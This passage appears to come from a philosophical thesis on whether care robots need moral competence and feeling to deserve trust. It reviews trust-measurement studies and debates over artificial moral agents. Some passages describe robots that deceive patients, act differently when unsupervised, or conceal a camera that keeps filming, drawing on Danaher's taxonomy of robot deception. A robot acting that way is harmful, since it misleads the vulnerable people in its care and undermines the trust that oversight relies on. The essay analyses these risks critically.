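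Ullman later asked 92 people to sort 41 trust-related terms into two to six groups and name each group. About three quarters made at least four groups, and the most common names matched the four earlier dimensions plus benevolence. In the last study of his dissertation, learning of a robot's or a person's kindness affected ratings of benevolence more than other ratings. Malle and Ullman nevertheless acknowledge that the ratings usually correlate strongly and that analyses typically find only two factors. People know that kindness and honesty are different things, but they may infer one from the other when they judge a particular robot, which would explain both results.

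The questionnaire has other weaknesses. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) points out that the questionnaire's developers validated it mainly by asking people online about written descriptions, so it may work less well with people who actually meet a robot. The developers of another scale, *Mortal vs. Machine*, left benevolence out because they believe current robots can't have genuine goodwill and because many people skip such questions. Malle and Ullman's "Does Not Fit" option makes these non-answers useful by showing how many people refuse to judge a robot morally at all.

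### A robot that shared its help unfairly

Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, used the MDMT with forty participants who each played three two-minute rounds of the video game Space Invaders against a real robot called Shutter. Participants received a one-dollar bonus for each round they won. A small humanoid robot, Nao, could shoot enemies on either player's side. In the first round, Nao helped both players equally. In each of the other two, it helped only one player for either the first or the second minute and helped both equally for the other minute. The favoured player was Shutter for half the participants and the participant for the other half.

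Moral trust in Nao averaged 4.21 after the fair round and about 2.6 after the unfair ones. The fair round always came first, so boredom or repetition may explain some of the fall, but the fall is large. Being favoured made no clear difference to moral trust, although favoured participants rated Nao's performance more highly than the others did.

These averages leave out everyone who thought the question made no sense. Participants marked the moral items, such as whether Nao had integrity, "not applicable" 41.4% of the time, compared with 5.2% for performance items such as whether it was reliable. This gives some support to the idea that moral trust in a robot is a category mistake, or at least that many people think so.

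Participants whom Nao had favoured marked the moral items as not applicable 50.4% of the time, compared with 32.5% for those it had disadvantaged. If people did this only because they believed that machines have no morals, it should not have mattered who got the help. Perhaps people who lose out look for someone to blame, or people who benefit would rather not ask whether the help was fair. Either way, people's willingness to apply moral words to a robot depends partly on what it has just done to them, so that willingness is poor evidence about whether the words apply.

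In *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, a set of slides for a talk, Malle reports a lower figure from his own research, in which about 20% of people decline to judge robots on moral trustworthiness. He adds that more people decline when the robot is simpler or looks simpler. A robot that bathed patients and argued with doctors might therefore get fewer refusals than Nao, which is 58 centimetres tall and played a video game in the experiment.

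Moral trust can also fall without a comparable fall in performance trust. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports a small experiment with a 32-centimetre humanoid at the University of Southern Denmark. A deliberate violation of trust significantly reduced participants' moral trust in the robot but not their trust in its performance. However, technical faults left only 14 usable participants, and the change in performance trust narrowly missed significance, so the experiment can't show that performance trust was unaffected.

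### Trust that the robot does not deserve

The MDMT measures perceived trustworthiness, as Malle and Ullman say. A high score shows that people expect a robot to be honest and reliable, but they may be wrong. The classic demonstration of misplaced trust is a 2016 evacuation experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech. A robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. Then an alarm went off, artificial smoke filled the corridor and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had just seen it fail. In further trials the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and even then most people did not leave by the way they had come in.

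The participants may have suspected that a university would not put them in real danger. If so, they were partly trusting the researchers, and their behaviour is weaker evidence that they trusted the robot. Wacquez and colleagues complain that research on robots almost entirely ignores this kind of trust in institutions, even though institutions design, build and deploy the robots. A patient may likewise trust a robot mainly because the hospital chose it. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the hospital tested the robot properly or just bought the cheapest one.

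People can trust a robot too much even when there is no emergency. Malle, Fischer and colleagues describe research in which people were willing to unlock a university dormitory for a talking robot that seemed to be delivering food. They attribute many such errors to features that are good evidence of a mental capacity in humans but not in robots. For example, a person who follows someone's gaze is usually attending to the same thing, but a robot can follow a gaze with a simple algorithm and no understanding. Physical features also affect what people expect. A torso, arms and fingers lead them to expect that a robot can perceive and act, while eyelashes, skin and clothes lead them to expect feelings and a sense of right and wrong. A manufacturer could therefore make a robot seem more moral by changing how it looks.

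People also infer one ability from another. A robot may be able to tutor a child but fail to notice that the child is choking on a toy. A parent would be unlikely to ask about this, because any human who can teach fractions can recognise choking. Modern language models make the problem worse in one respect, because a robot that chats fluently about the child's day seems even more like an adult who would notice.

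Malle, Fischer and colleagues consider several remedies and find none sufficient. A manual can list what a robot can't do, but people don't read manuals. Showing children a robot's mechanics did not stop them from treating it socially. Advertising could be more honest, but manufacturers have to please their funders and want to impress journalists. The robot could say when it is unable or forbidden to do something, which is more promising because the warning comes when the person needs it. But a robot can only warn people about limits it can detect, so if it doesn't recognise that someone is choking, it won't tell anyone that it missed it.

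### Beyond competence

A trustworthy robot would need the ability to act well, some commitment to doing so, and consistency in doing it. People would also need evidence of its commitment and consistency.

A robot's commitments matter most when it has a reason to break them. Suppose a robot nurse has told a patient that it will return at six, and at five to six a second patient falls. A competent robot would go to the second patient, but a committed one would also ask somebody to look in on the first and tell him afterwards why it was late. A robot should also be careful about what it promises, because if it agrees to everything, it will often break its word, however kindly it means to be. The robot's owner has to respect these commitments too. If the manufacturer can change the robot's priorities overnight with a software update, a patient has little reason to rely on a promise the robot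 made the day before unless the manufacturer honours it.

The MDMT treats consistency as part of performance trust, but moral conduct needs it just as much. A robot should be as gentle with a rude patient as with a charming one, and as honest when unsupervised as during an inspection. The language models that changed their ethical verdicts when researchers reworded a case would fail this requirement. Consistency alone is not enough, because a robot that ignores every complaint about pain is also consistent.

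Malle's recent slides list what a robot would need to be morally trustworthy, rather than just appear so. The ethical dimension requires norm competence, the transparent one requires self-monitoring, explanation and truthfulness, and the benevolent one requires goals, manners, perspective taking and empathy. These requirements go well beyond norms and partly cover the good aims that the trickster lacked. But a person deciding whether to trust a robot also has to find out whether it has these properties.

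Malle, Fischer and colleagues call transparency about a robot's capabilities a precondition for justified trust. Baier similarly held that trusting another person is reasonable only if we have good grounds for confidence in their good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The weaker condition suits sleeping among strangers on a train, since most of them mean no harm. It suits a care robot less well if its maker earns more when the patient buys more, because that incentive is already a reason to look more closely.

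The most useful evidence that a robot is trustworthy would look different if it were not. Politeness and repaying a small loan on time don't meet this standard, because a trickster can do both to gain trust. A daughter who wants to know whether the robot called her father's doctor four times can compare its record with the doctor's phone. She can't inspect its reasoning, so she also needs independent testers who have tried to make the robot lie, cut corners or neglect a patient, and who publish the failures. If her father has dementia, he can't make these checks himself, so even if he trusts the robot completely, whether he is right to do so depends on what other people have checked.

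## Whether moral competence is a prerequisite

A care robot should be tested for moral competence only if it needs that competence for some purpose. It might need it to avoid harming people, to win public acceptance, to deserve moral trust, or to have permission to act autonomously. Permission here means that the people who deploy the robot are morally justified in letting it choose when nobody can step in. Strictly speaking, moral competence is a prerequisite for one of these purposes only if nothing else would achieve that purpose. If a sensor, a locked door or a watchful nurse would work just as well, moral competence is only one option.

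Public acceptance is the easiest of the four purposes to settle, because it does not require moral competence. Households buy tens of millions of robots a year, mostly floor cleaners, without expecting any moral competence from them. In the evacuation experiment at Georgia Tech, people even followed a robot they had just seen fail. A childcare robot might sell better if it seemed kind, whether or not it was morally competent.

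### Why fixed rules run out

Malle thought it pointless to program all of a robot's norms in advance, since unfamiliar tasks would keep requiring new ones. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* (2016), goes further and argues that any ordinary situation can turn into one where the robot may hurt somebody whether or not it acts. Robots work in an "open" world, where they meet objects and events their designers did not foresee. Letting them learn does not solve the problem, because it gives designers even less control.

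His examples are small accidents. A robot vacuum cleaner starts while a cat is sitting on it, and the cat sprains its ankle jumping off. A realistic crying doll makes a toddler cry. A warehouse robot stops suddenly because a worker has come too close, and the worker runs into it. These robots all have built-in precautions, and in the warehouse the precaution causes the accident.

Scheutz then tries to repair a robot's decision rules one at a time. If the robot has a rule to do action A in situation S, and A is wrong in S, the designer can put A on a list of forbidden actions, like the one in the control software from Scheutz's laboratory. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong, so the designer forbids inaction too and has the robot choose the best permitted action. But if every option is forbidden, there is no permitted action to choose. The designer could let the robot pick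 the option with the highest utility, the number it uses to rank its options, but that number need not reflect anything moral.

Adding moral values to a robot's utility calculation creates new problems. The robot may not know how much each person stands to lose, and may have no time to find out. Other factors can also distort the result. For example, a robot might call for help and wait, rather than carry a severely wounded person to hospital, to save energy. Scheutz concludes that robots must be able to weigh duties, norms and values explicitly, as a human carer does when she asks herself whether she could later justify breaking a rule.

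This argument is persuasive for real dilemmas but less so for the accidents. The vacuum cleaner had not detected the cat, so it did not make a bad moral choice. A weight sensor would have protected the cat, and without one, even a perfect understanding of our duties to animals would not have helped.

### The case for safe machines

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that we should generally prefer the sensor. They criticise six reasons for building artificial moral agents. These machines go beyond built-in safety and reason morally about a situation without a human's input at the time. A robot with all five elements on Malle's list would be an artificial moral agent.

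They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly is in a morally charged situation, because it could hurt a frail resident. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an artificial intelligence system, listens to emergency calls for patterns in the caller's speech and breathing that are linked to heart attacks. Lives may depend on Corti, but it passes its findings to a human operator, who decides what to do and so keeps the moral role.

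Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use this distinction to argue against the claim that moral machines are inevitable. A hospital that gives a robot a moral role has made a choice it could have avoided, as Corti shows. Without such a role, a robot needs moral reasoning no more than the hospital's coffee machines do.

They also think that engineers already know how to prevent harm. Lifts have sensors that stop the doors closing on people, and lawnmowers have guards around the blades. Where a machine would still be too dangerous, people restrict its use, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Restrictions work even for unpredictable machines. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, may not know its next move, but it can't hurt anyone because it only plays Go. If every machine that could cause harm needed moral reasoning, kettles would need it, and so would televisions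 that might leak their owners' data.

Finally, they object to reducing ethics to safety. Ethics also concerns rights, freedom and what makes a life good, so engineers who only want to prevent injuries should call their robots "safe" rather than "moral". The word "moral" encourages people to believe that a robot cares about them, which may help sales but is deceptive. They therefore recommend a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

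One of the main claims van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute is Scheutz's statement that building morally competent robots is the "only way to minimize human harm". They leave out a qualification that appears in the preprint of his chapter: "short of prohibiting the deployment of autonomous robots", which he considered unrealistic. Scheutz had therefore already accepted that a ban would also prevent harm. But he mentioned only a complete ban, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that milder restrictions are possible. For example, a hospital can use a robot to lift patients without letting it decide whom to lift first.

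Their argument weakens premise 1 more than premise 2. It shows that, at least in some jobs, a robot can be useful around people without making its own moral choices, but not that a robot with a moral role could do without moral competence. Someone who would never let the therapy dog decide about medication presumably thinks the dog would decide badly, and Malle would agree.

### When safety is not enough

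*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate answers to the critique from co-authors who often disagree. Adam Poulsen, who studies care robots, would welcome a moral therapy dog because he thinks a dog that understood the residents' values would give them a better experience. He may be right, but that would make moral competence desirable rather than necessary.

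Fabio Fossa replies that Corti proves little because it only supports human operators. He argues that a machine that replaced them completely would also take over the moral part of their work. Alejandro Rosas disagrees. He thinks a Corti reliable enough to send ambulances by itself still wouldn't need moral reasoning. Like a cash machine, it would work in a narrow field, and its designers could settle the few relevant moral rules in advance.

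Each of them could be right about a different emergency service. If an ambulance is always free, the service only needs a rule that sends one whenever a heart attack is likely. If two people collapse and only one ambulance is free, someone has to choose between them. A designer could write a rule for that too, such as sending the ambulance to the nearer patient, but she would be making a moral decision about people whose circumstances she does not know.

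In *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they describe three kinds of case where safety is not enough. First, a robot can allow harm by doing nothing, as a merely safe robot would if it left you in a river. Second, a robot may have to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would if there were too little medicine. Third, safety can conflict with another value. A robot designed only for safety might try to ensure that a patient always takes her medicine, even when she has decided not to. Formosa and Ryan think a robot needs moral reasoning in such cases only if leaving the judgement to a human is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

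The conflict between safety and other values matters most for care. Fossa imagines a very weak patient, still of sound mind, who decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her without injuring her. A rule against hurting people would permit this perfectly safe feeding, even though it wrongs her. The same rule would forbid the push in Susan and Michael Anderson's example, where a robot minding a child rightly pushes him over to stop him running in front of a car.

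Sison and Redín (2021) answer in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* that a second robot could do the rescuing. But the second robot would still have to tell a drowning man from a swimmer and decide whom to save first. Their better answer is that a robot faces the remaining conflicts only if humans allow it to work without humans, and the law could forbid that, as it forbids selling guns to minors.

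However, Poulsen and the Andersons both point to a shortage of carers, so such a law could leave someone who wants to stay in her own home with nobody to care for her. The shortage is a reason to want robots that can work alone, but it does not show that the available robots are fit to do so. A government could also respond to the shortage by paying carers more.

Sison and Redín's deeper reason for rejecting moral machines is that robots do not meet the Aristotelian standard for moral agents, who act voluntarily, choose their ends as well as their means, and exercise judgement in every area of life. A robot pursues goals set by its algorithm, usually in one area. Aristotle also distinguished production (*poiesis*), which aims at a separate result such as a chair, from action (*praxis*), which is good or bad in itself. On this view, machines can only produce, so a robot that gently persuades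 a patient to eat produces a result but does not perform a kind action.

If they are right, a robot cannot be a moral agent in the full sense. But Malle set that question aside, and premise 2 doesn't depend on it. The patient who refuses food needs a robot that can tell she means it and will then stop feeding her. Whether stopping counts as *praxis* matters much less to her. If only a being with practical wisdom could recognise such a refusal, premise 3 would be false for this role and we should keep robots out of it, but premise 2 would be unaffected.

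A moratorium on sales needs more support than these doubts provide. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who tries to flee a violent partner after a few drinks, but her car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting. They use the case to show how hard it is for a machine to judge what counts as misuse. But an ordinary ignition lock with no moral reasoning would strand her too, and that is hardly enough reason to ban ignition locks. If the worry is that buyers will think a robot loves them, stricter advertising rules would address it without preventing well-informed adults from buying one. Alan Winfield, another of Poulsen's co-authors, shares many of the critics' doubts but thought their call for a moratorium premature, because nobody had started to develop such machines commercially.

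Academics have not settled whether to develop artificial moral agents. Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024. One openly favoured development, two opposed it and seven were neutral. But a single reviewer selected the papers, partly by following citations, so these numbers do not reliably measure opinion in the field.

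### Public trust and deserved trust

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also discuss trust, but they address a narrower claim than premise 2. They criticise the argument that giving robots moral competence will put the public at ease and so lead people to accept them. They point out that people may accept an unacceptable practice, such as the tracking of their phones. They also adopt Baier's distinction between trust and reliance, and say that we rely on inanimate objects rather than trust them.

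They also ask whom or what the public should trust. If it is the algorithm, it must be open to scrutiny, along with the decisions behind it and the alternatives. If it is the designers, the designers need a code of conduct. If it is the development process, that process needs standards and certificates, like those for Fairtrade goods. They find it inconsistent to say that robots need moral competence because robots are unpredictable, and also to expect people to trust them. They concede that we may trust unpredictable people, but ask for more clarity about how much unpredictability to expect from a machine.

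Malle could accept most of this. Premise 2 is about when a robot deserves trust, so it could be true even if moral competence did nothing to reassure the public. The demand for scrutiny, codes and certificates applies to any care robot, including a morally competent one.

The charge of inconsistency is weak. A man may not know what a good nurse will say to his wife tonight, yet be confident that the nurse won't lie to her or mock her. Moral competence is supposed to give a robot the same combination of flexible behaviour and firm limits. Rosas similarly argues in Poulsen and colleagues that robots are dangerously unpredictable when they can learn about any subject but have no moral directives, so adding directives to earn people's trust is consistent.

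It is less certain that moral reasoning would make a given robot more trustworthy. Formosa and Ryan think it could make a robot either more or less so. A robot that can reason about ethics might decide to deceive a patient with dementia so that she takes her medicine, whereas a simple dispenser cannot deceive her. Winfield doubts that moral machines would increase public trust, and notes that nobody will know until there are proper field trials.

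It is hard to deny, however, that a robot must be morally competent to deserve moral trust. A patient who trusts a robot to be honest with him expects it to avoid misleading him even when a misleading answer would be easier. A robot that cannot tell a misleading answer from an honest one does not deserve that trust, even if it has never misled anyone. The critics' best reply is that people don't need to place moral trust in many robots, because they can rely on the machine and trust the humans who run it.

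### Three robots

The strength of that reply depends on the robot. The first example is a pill dispenser that releases an old man's tablets at eight o'clock, keeps the rest locked away and messages his daughter if he hasn't taken them by nine. An overdose could kill him, so the situation is morally charged, but the lock prevents one. The one real moral question is whether his daughter should know about every missed tablet, and he and his family can settle that when they set up the dispenser. The dispenser needs no moral competence for any of the four purposes, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins are entirely right about it.

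A robot that lifts patients out of bed is more complicated. It has to adjust its grip and speed to each body, so it has some autonomy, but good sensors and a limit on force can prevent most injuries. Suppose a confused patient in a wet bed shouts that she doesn't want anyone to move her. If a nurse is standing beside the robot, he can talk to her, find out what is frightening her and decide whether to go ahead. The robot only has to lower her gently when he presses a button.

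Now suppose that the hospital saves money by leaving the robot alone on the ward at night. The robot has to treat her shouting as either a refusal or confusion. If it always stops, she may lie in a wet bed until morning, but if it never stops, it will sometimes handle people against their will. A rule that it must always ring a nurse would solve the problem only if there were a nurse to answer. The robot therefore needs moral competence because of how the hospital staffs the ward, even though its motors and software are the same as before.

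Poulsen proposes a compromise for an autonomous wheelchair, in which safety always comes first and the chair makes moral decisions only within the limits safety sets. An impatient user may take over the steering, because his independence matters, but the chair locks him out if he is about to hit someone. These priorities are sensible, although a fixed rule could do the same thing. They are also less useful in the case of the woman in the wet bed, since neither lifting her nor leaving her is necessarily physically dangerous.

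The third robot is a live-in companion that talks with a widow all day, fetches things for her and acts without supervision. One evening, she mentions that she has stopped taking her heart tablets because they make her dizzy, and asks it not to tell her son. The robot could keep her secret, tell her son, or try to persuade her to ring her doctor. She might die if it keeps the secret, but telling her son would betray her confidence. A force sensor can't help it decide, and doing nothing would mean keeping the secret. Even Rosas, who thinks fixed rules are enough for the healthcare robots of his time, accepts that a robot meant to make patients feel cared for might need some moral reasoning.

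If the designers told the companion to refer every difficult matter to a human, it would still have to decide which matters are difficult. If it reported everything, the widow would have no privacy, and if it reported only falls and fires, it would miss the tablets. A robot that refers decisions to humans therefore needs less moral competence than one that makes them, but it must at least recognise when something is morally at stake.

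Moral competence is a prerequisite for permitting a robot's use when the robot must make choices that could wrong someone and no human can make them in time. The pill dispenser never meets this condition, the lifting robot meets it when the nurse leaves, and the companion meets it from the first day. Once a robot meets it, moral competence is also necessary for avoiding harm, but only where preventing the harm requires moral judgement, because guards and sensors still prevent other harm. A robot needs moral competence to deserve moral trust at any level of autonomy, although nobody needs to place moral trust in a pill dispenser. Premise 2 therefore holds for robots that make their own moral choices, but premise 1 is true of far fewer care jobs than Malle suggested.

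### Keeping a general-purpose robot narrow

A robot is easiest to restrict to a narrow context when it can do only one thing. In 2026, however, companies are building robots around general-purpose models, which learn from very broad data and can take on many kinds of tasks. Robbins has since developed his idea of restriction into what he calls "envelopment". As Formosa and Ryan summarize it, we envelop a machine when we know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so the dishes cannot hit anyone.

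A companion run by a general-purpose model would fail this test for at least two reasons. Its manufacturer may have licensed the model from another company without knowing everything in the training data, and the person it lives with can say anything to it. Physical actions are easier to limit, because engineers can cap the robot's speed and force and keep it out of the medicine cabinet. These limits will hold whatever the model outputs, as long as the model cannot change them. A lifting robot could therefore use such a model to interpret a nurse's spoken orders and still be narrow, if the model can only choose among a few approved movements and the nurse confirms each one.

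Limiting a conversation is much harder. Suppose the manufacturer restricts the widow's companion to talking about meals and the weather, and at breakfast she says she would rather not wake up tomorrow. A robot that responded by talking about the weather would fail her badly, even though it kept to its permitted topics. Calling her son might be right, but not if she was only complaining about a poor night's sleep. Scheutz treats the ability to detect morally charged situations as part of moral competence, and a companion that holds conversations needs at least that ability, even if it makes no other moral decisions.

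Some household robots in 2026 do only a narrow range of tasks alone, mainly because they can't yet do more. 1X's NEO, for example, depends on a remote operator for unfamiliar tasks, which also keeps a person available for some of the harder decisions. As such robots improve, owners will need the operator less, and a manufacturer that keeps its robot narrow will be deliberately selling a less useful product. Fossa expects this kind of pressure. He argues that a machine that froze whenever it met a moral question would not really be autonomous, and would therefore be less attractive to buyers.

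## Whether a robot must feel or care to be trusted

A robot nurse that always did the right thing would keep its promises, tell patients the truth, stop when they refused treatment and make the best decision it could when no doctor answered. According to premise 4, it would merit trust in its role. But it might feel nothing for a man begging it for morphine, and several philosophers think this would prevent it from being moral at all. If trust depends on good will, as Baier thought, and good will requires feeling, the patient could rely on this robot but couldn't trust it.

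### Malle on emotion and caring

Malle found little evidence that emotion is necessary for moral judgement, though he left the question open to later research. People who notice that somebody has broken a norm often feel bad about it, but it is unclear what the feeling does. It might mark the event as important, make people look for its cause, or bias them towards evidence that lets them blame someone. People can also make moral judgements with little feeling, and emotions such as anger seem to depend on some thinking about what happened. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that are indispensable when humans make moral decisions. Malle could accept this, because humans may need empathy for something that a differently built agent can do without it.

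A robot that judges correctly might still do nothing for the patient. Malle expected an unselfish robot to need less empathy than humans do, but it still needs some reason to help, and being unselfish doesn't give it one.

Malle thought that unselfish goals could not easily replace empathy as a source of trust. People trust someone who responds to suffering with empathy far more than someone who assesses it coldly, even if the cold assessment is correct. A robot could perceive someone's pain and talk about it sympathetically without feeling it. But Malle warned that such talk must not be just a script or a deceptive way to win trust. The robot has to show that it values things and cares about what happens.

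Malle explained what caring could be in a machine by borrowing an approach from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that many mental words describe tendencies to act rather than hidden inner events. For Ryle, a vain man is one who tends to do things like boasting, whether or not he has any special feeling of vanity. Malle suggested that researchers study which behaviour people treat as a sign of caring, such as a willingness to attend to someone, give them priority, invest in them and help them. On this view, the robot nurse would care about the cancer patient if it noticed that he had gone quiet, left the clean linen until later, spent the evening trying to reach a doctor and made him more comfortable in the meantime.

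The trickster did similar things for the widow, but a tendency includes what someone would do in other circumstances, and he would have stopped attending to her when she ran out of money. On a Rylean account he never cared about her, and we can say so without having to show that he lacked a feeling. Caring in this sense could provide the good aims that a merely skilful robot lacks, but it is hard to verify because nobody can watch a robot in every circumstance.

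### What a moral zombie lacks

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a being could not be a moral agent. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends just as humans do, but without pity or guilt. Véliz thinks that robots and algorithms resemble moral zombies, at least in some of their tasks, and that they cannot be moral agents either.

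Véliz's key premise is that a being that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain would be moving for the reason the woman gave. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction. It doesn't want to relieve the person's arms, and it doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. That is a fair description of the algorithm that Malle and colleagues proposed for conflicting norms.

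Véliz thinks people need some experience of pleasure and pain to sympathise with those they help, but it needn't be exactly the same experience. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what pain is like. But she doesn't think that feeling pleasure and pain is enough. Psychopaths feel pain, though perhaps less than other people, and she doesn't count them as full moral agents because they lack emotions such as guilt.

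Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, rejects Véliz's premise. On a popular account of desire, a desire is a state that works with beliefs to produce action, however it feels. Someone can want a marker for writing on a whiteboard without any special sensation of wanting it. So if a robot believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and helps for that reason, it has acted for a moral reason.

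Semler also argues that moral understanding doesn't require feeling. She uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. A robot nurse could explain why it is wrong to leave a patient in pain, and work out that the same applies to a patient who can't speak. It would need cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what others feel, but wouldn't have to share their feelings.

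Véliz demands at least some experience, but Semler replies that our own experience is often a poor guide. Having been sad doesn't entitle anyone to say they understand depression. People also know it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they can't imagine what its pain is like. These examples show that moral understanding can extend far beyond what we have felt, but not that it can arise without any feeling, because everyone in them has felt something. Semler admits this, and accepts that her claim is partly speculative because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

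Her argument about motivation is weaker. She says that if moral motivation required feelings, we would have to accept something like psychological egoism, the view that people always act for their own benefit, which most philosophers reject. But compassion can move a nurse to help a patient even if she isn't doing it to feel better herself. Véliz can therefore say that feelings are necessary for moral motivation without accepting egoism.

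Véliz struggles to answer the objection that a machine is a moral agent if it behaves exactly like one. She replies that programmers can give a machine only proxies for moral reasons. A robot whose rule was never to make anyone cry couldn't vaccinate children, and an exception for vaccines wouldn't help with the next unforeseen case. This is a serious problem for real robots, including those that learn from examples, which may learn a proxy too. But it shows only that they might fail to behave like moral agents, not what they would lack if they succeeded. She also worries that calling algorithms moral agents would let their makers escape blame. That is a good reason to keep holding the makers responsible, but it has no bearing on whether the machine understands pain.

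Malle's claim doesn't require the robot to be a full moral agent. The woman mainly needs the zombie to get off her foot whenever it is hurting her, and to notice other ways of hurting her that nobody told it about. Véliz's objection would refute premise 4 if only feelings could make an agent this dependable. Neither Véliz nor Semler can settle that by argument alone, because it depends on which machines engineers manage to build.

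### Remorse and moral authority

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) thinks engineers have misunderstood ethics. He imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, his father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that has learned from ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

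Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish to rely on an app for the decision about his father, though it would be sensible to use one to calculate mortgage payments. Anyone could do that calculation, but what to do about his father is Adam's decision. If he later feels remorse, it will be about what he did, not what the app worked out.

Following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow concludes that moral problems are always problems for particular people. The force of moral advice also depends on who gives it, so the same sentence can be profound when an admirable person says it and banal when printed on a tea towel. He argues that a machine hasn't lived the kind of life that would give its advice that force. It also can't face a moral problem, because we can't make sense of the idea that guilt might blight its life or that forgiveness might transform it.

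Sparrow's key premise is that only a being that could intelligibly feel remorse can act ethically. One objection is that a robot could serve some of the purposes of remorse without suffering. If a nurse gives the wrong dose, her remorse matters partly because it shows that she understands what she did and will be more careful. A robot could admit the error, tell the family and change how it checks doses. The family might reasonably want somebody to feel sorry as well, and on Sparrow's view that would have to be a human.

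His point about advice also applies to only part of a nurse's work. A dying man who wonders whether to forgive his brother may get better advice from someone who has quarrelled with her own brother. But when he asks for morphine, he needs a good decision, and the personal experience of whoever makes it matters much less.

### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short paper, summarises and criticises a related objection to autonomous weapons from Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. They think it would be wrong to use these weapons in war even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as humans do, because the weapons could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They give the example of a racist soldier who fights in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. Even if he shoots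 only legitimate targets, they think we have a reason not to send him. They compare a machine to a sociopath, who isn't moved by moral reasons at all. But they don't call for an absolute ban, and they accept that large enough benefits could outweigh their objection.

The same argument would apply to a robot that decides which of two patients gets the last dose of a drug. The argument assumes that machines can't act for moral reasons, and that an agent's reasons matter even when it does the right thing. Semler denies the first assumption. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) questions how strong an objection the second can support. Human soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons, so it may be better to use a weapon that can't act for the wrong ones. Similarly, a tired nurse on a hospital ward might make a rude patient wait for his painkillers out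 of spite. A robot without resentment wouldn't, although its manufacturer might have bad motives that affect how it behaves.

The comparison with a sociopath is also not straightforward. People are uneasy about a sociopath largely because they suspect he would behave badly if the rules changed or nobody were watching. If we knew he would always treat people well, the remaining objection would be to his character. That objection matters more to a patient who wants her nurse to respect her than to one who just wants to get through the night safely.

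### Is the appearance of feeling enough?

In *Moral appearances* (2010), Coeckelbergh accepts that robots don't have feelings, and that a robot that only followed rules might be dangerously like a psychopath. But he thinks future robots could learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He isn't very worried by this, because human morality also relies on appearances. Patients, for example, accept a nurse's sympathy without checking what she is feeling.

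This defence assumes that appearances work the same way with robots as with people, which Sparrow denies. He argues that we normally see sadness in a person's face rather than inferring a hidden state from it, and that we doubt what we see only in unusual circumstances, such as at the theatre. With a machine, in his view, no amount of output can remove the doubt about whether that output reflects anything inside.

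In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher defends a view he calls ethical behaviourism. He thinks that if a robot consistently behaves like a being we already agree has moral standing, we should accept that the robot has it too. We know about other people's minds through their behaviour, he argues, so it would be inconsistent to demand other evidence from a robot. He doesn't deny that inner experiences exist or matter. Danaher is mainly concerned with how we should treat robots, but the same reasoning could be used to argue that a robot cares about us.

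Danaher's argument is weak where it assumes that the same behaviour is equally good evidence of feeling in humans and robots. Other people have brains like ours, and they cried as babies before they could have learned that sympathy is useful. A robot may say kind things because its designers trained it on many kind sentences, knowing that customers like them, which would explain its words even if it felt nothing. The argument works better for caring in Ryle's sense, because a robot's origins then matter only if they affect what it would do. If it would keep attending to a patient when this was inconvenient, unprofitable and unobserved, it cares about him in that sense, whatever its designers intended.

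### "I am sorry you are in pain"

When the robot nurse tells the cancer patient that it is sorry he is in pain, it may not be lying. Lying is, roughly, saying something you believe is false, and the robot may have no beliefs about its own feelings. "I'm sorry" is also often just a courtesy. A receptionist who says she is sorry that the doctor is running late may feel nothing, and nobody thinks she is a liar. Still, if the patient concludes that the robot is suffering with him, he is probably wrong, and its designers may have intended that mistake.

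In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception. A robot commits external state deception if it misleads someone about the world, for instance by saying the doctor is on his way when he isn't. In superficial state deception, it suggests that it has a capacity or inner state it lacks, such as sorrow. In hidden state deception, it conceals one it does have, for instance by politely turning its head away while another camera keeps filming. Danaher considers this a form of betrayal. He argues that the superficial kind is not really deception, since on his behaviourist view a consistent performance is all we can ask for.

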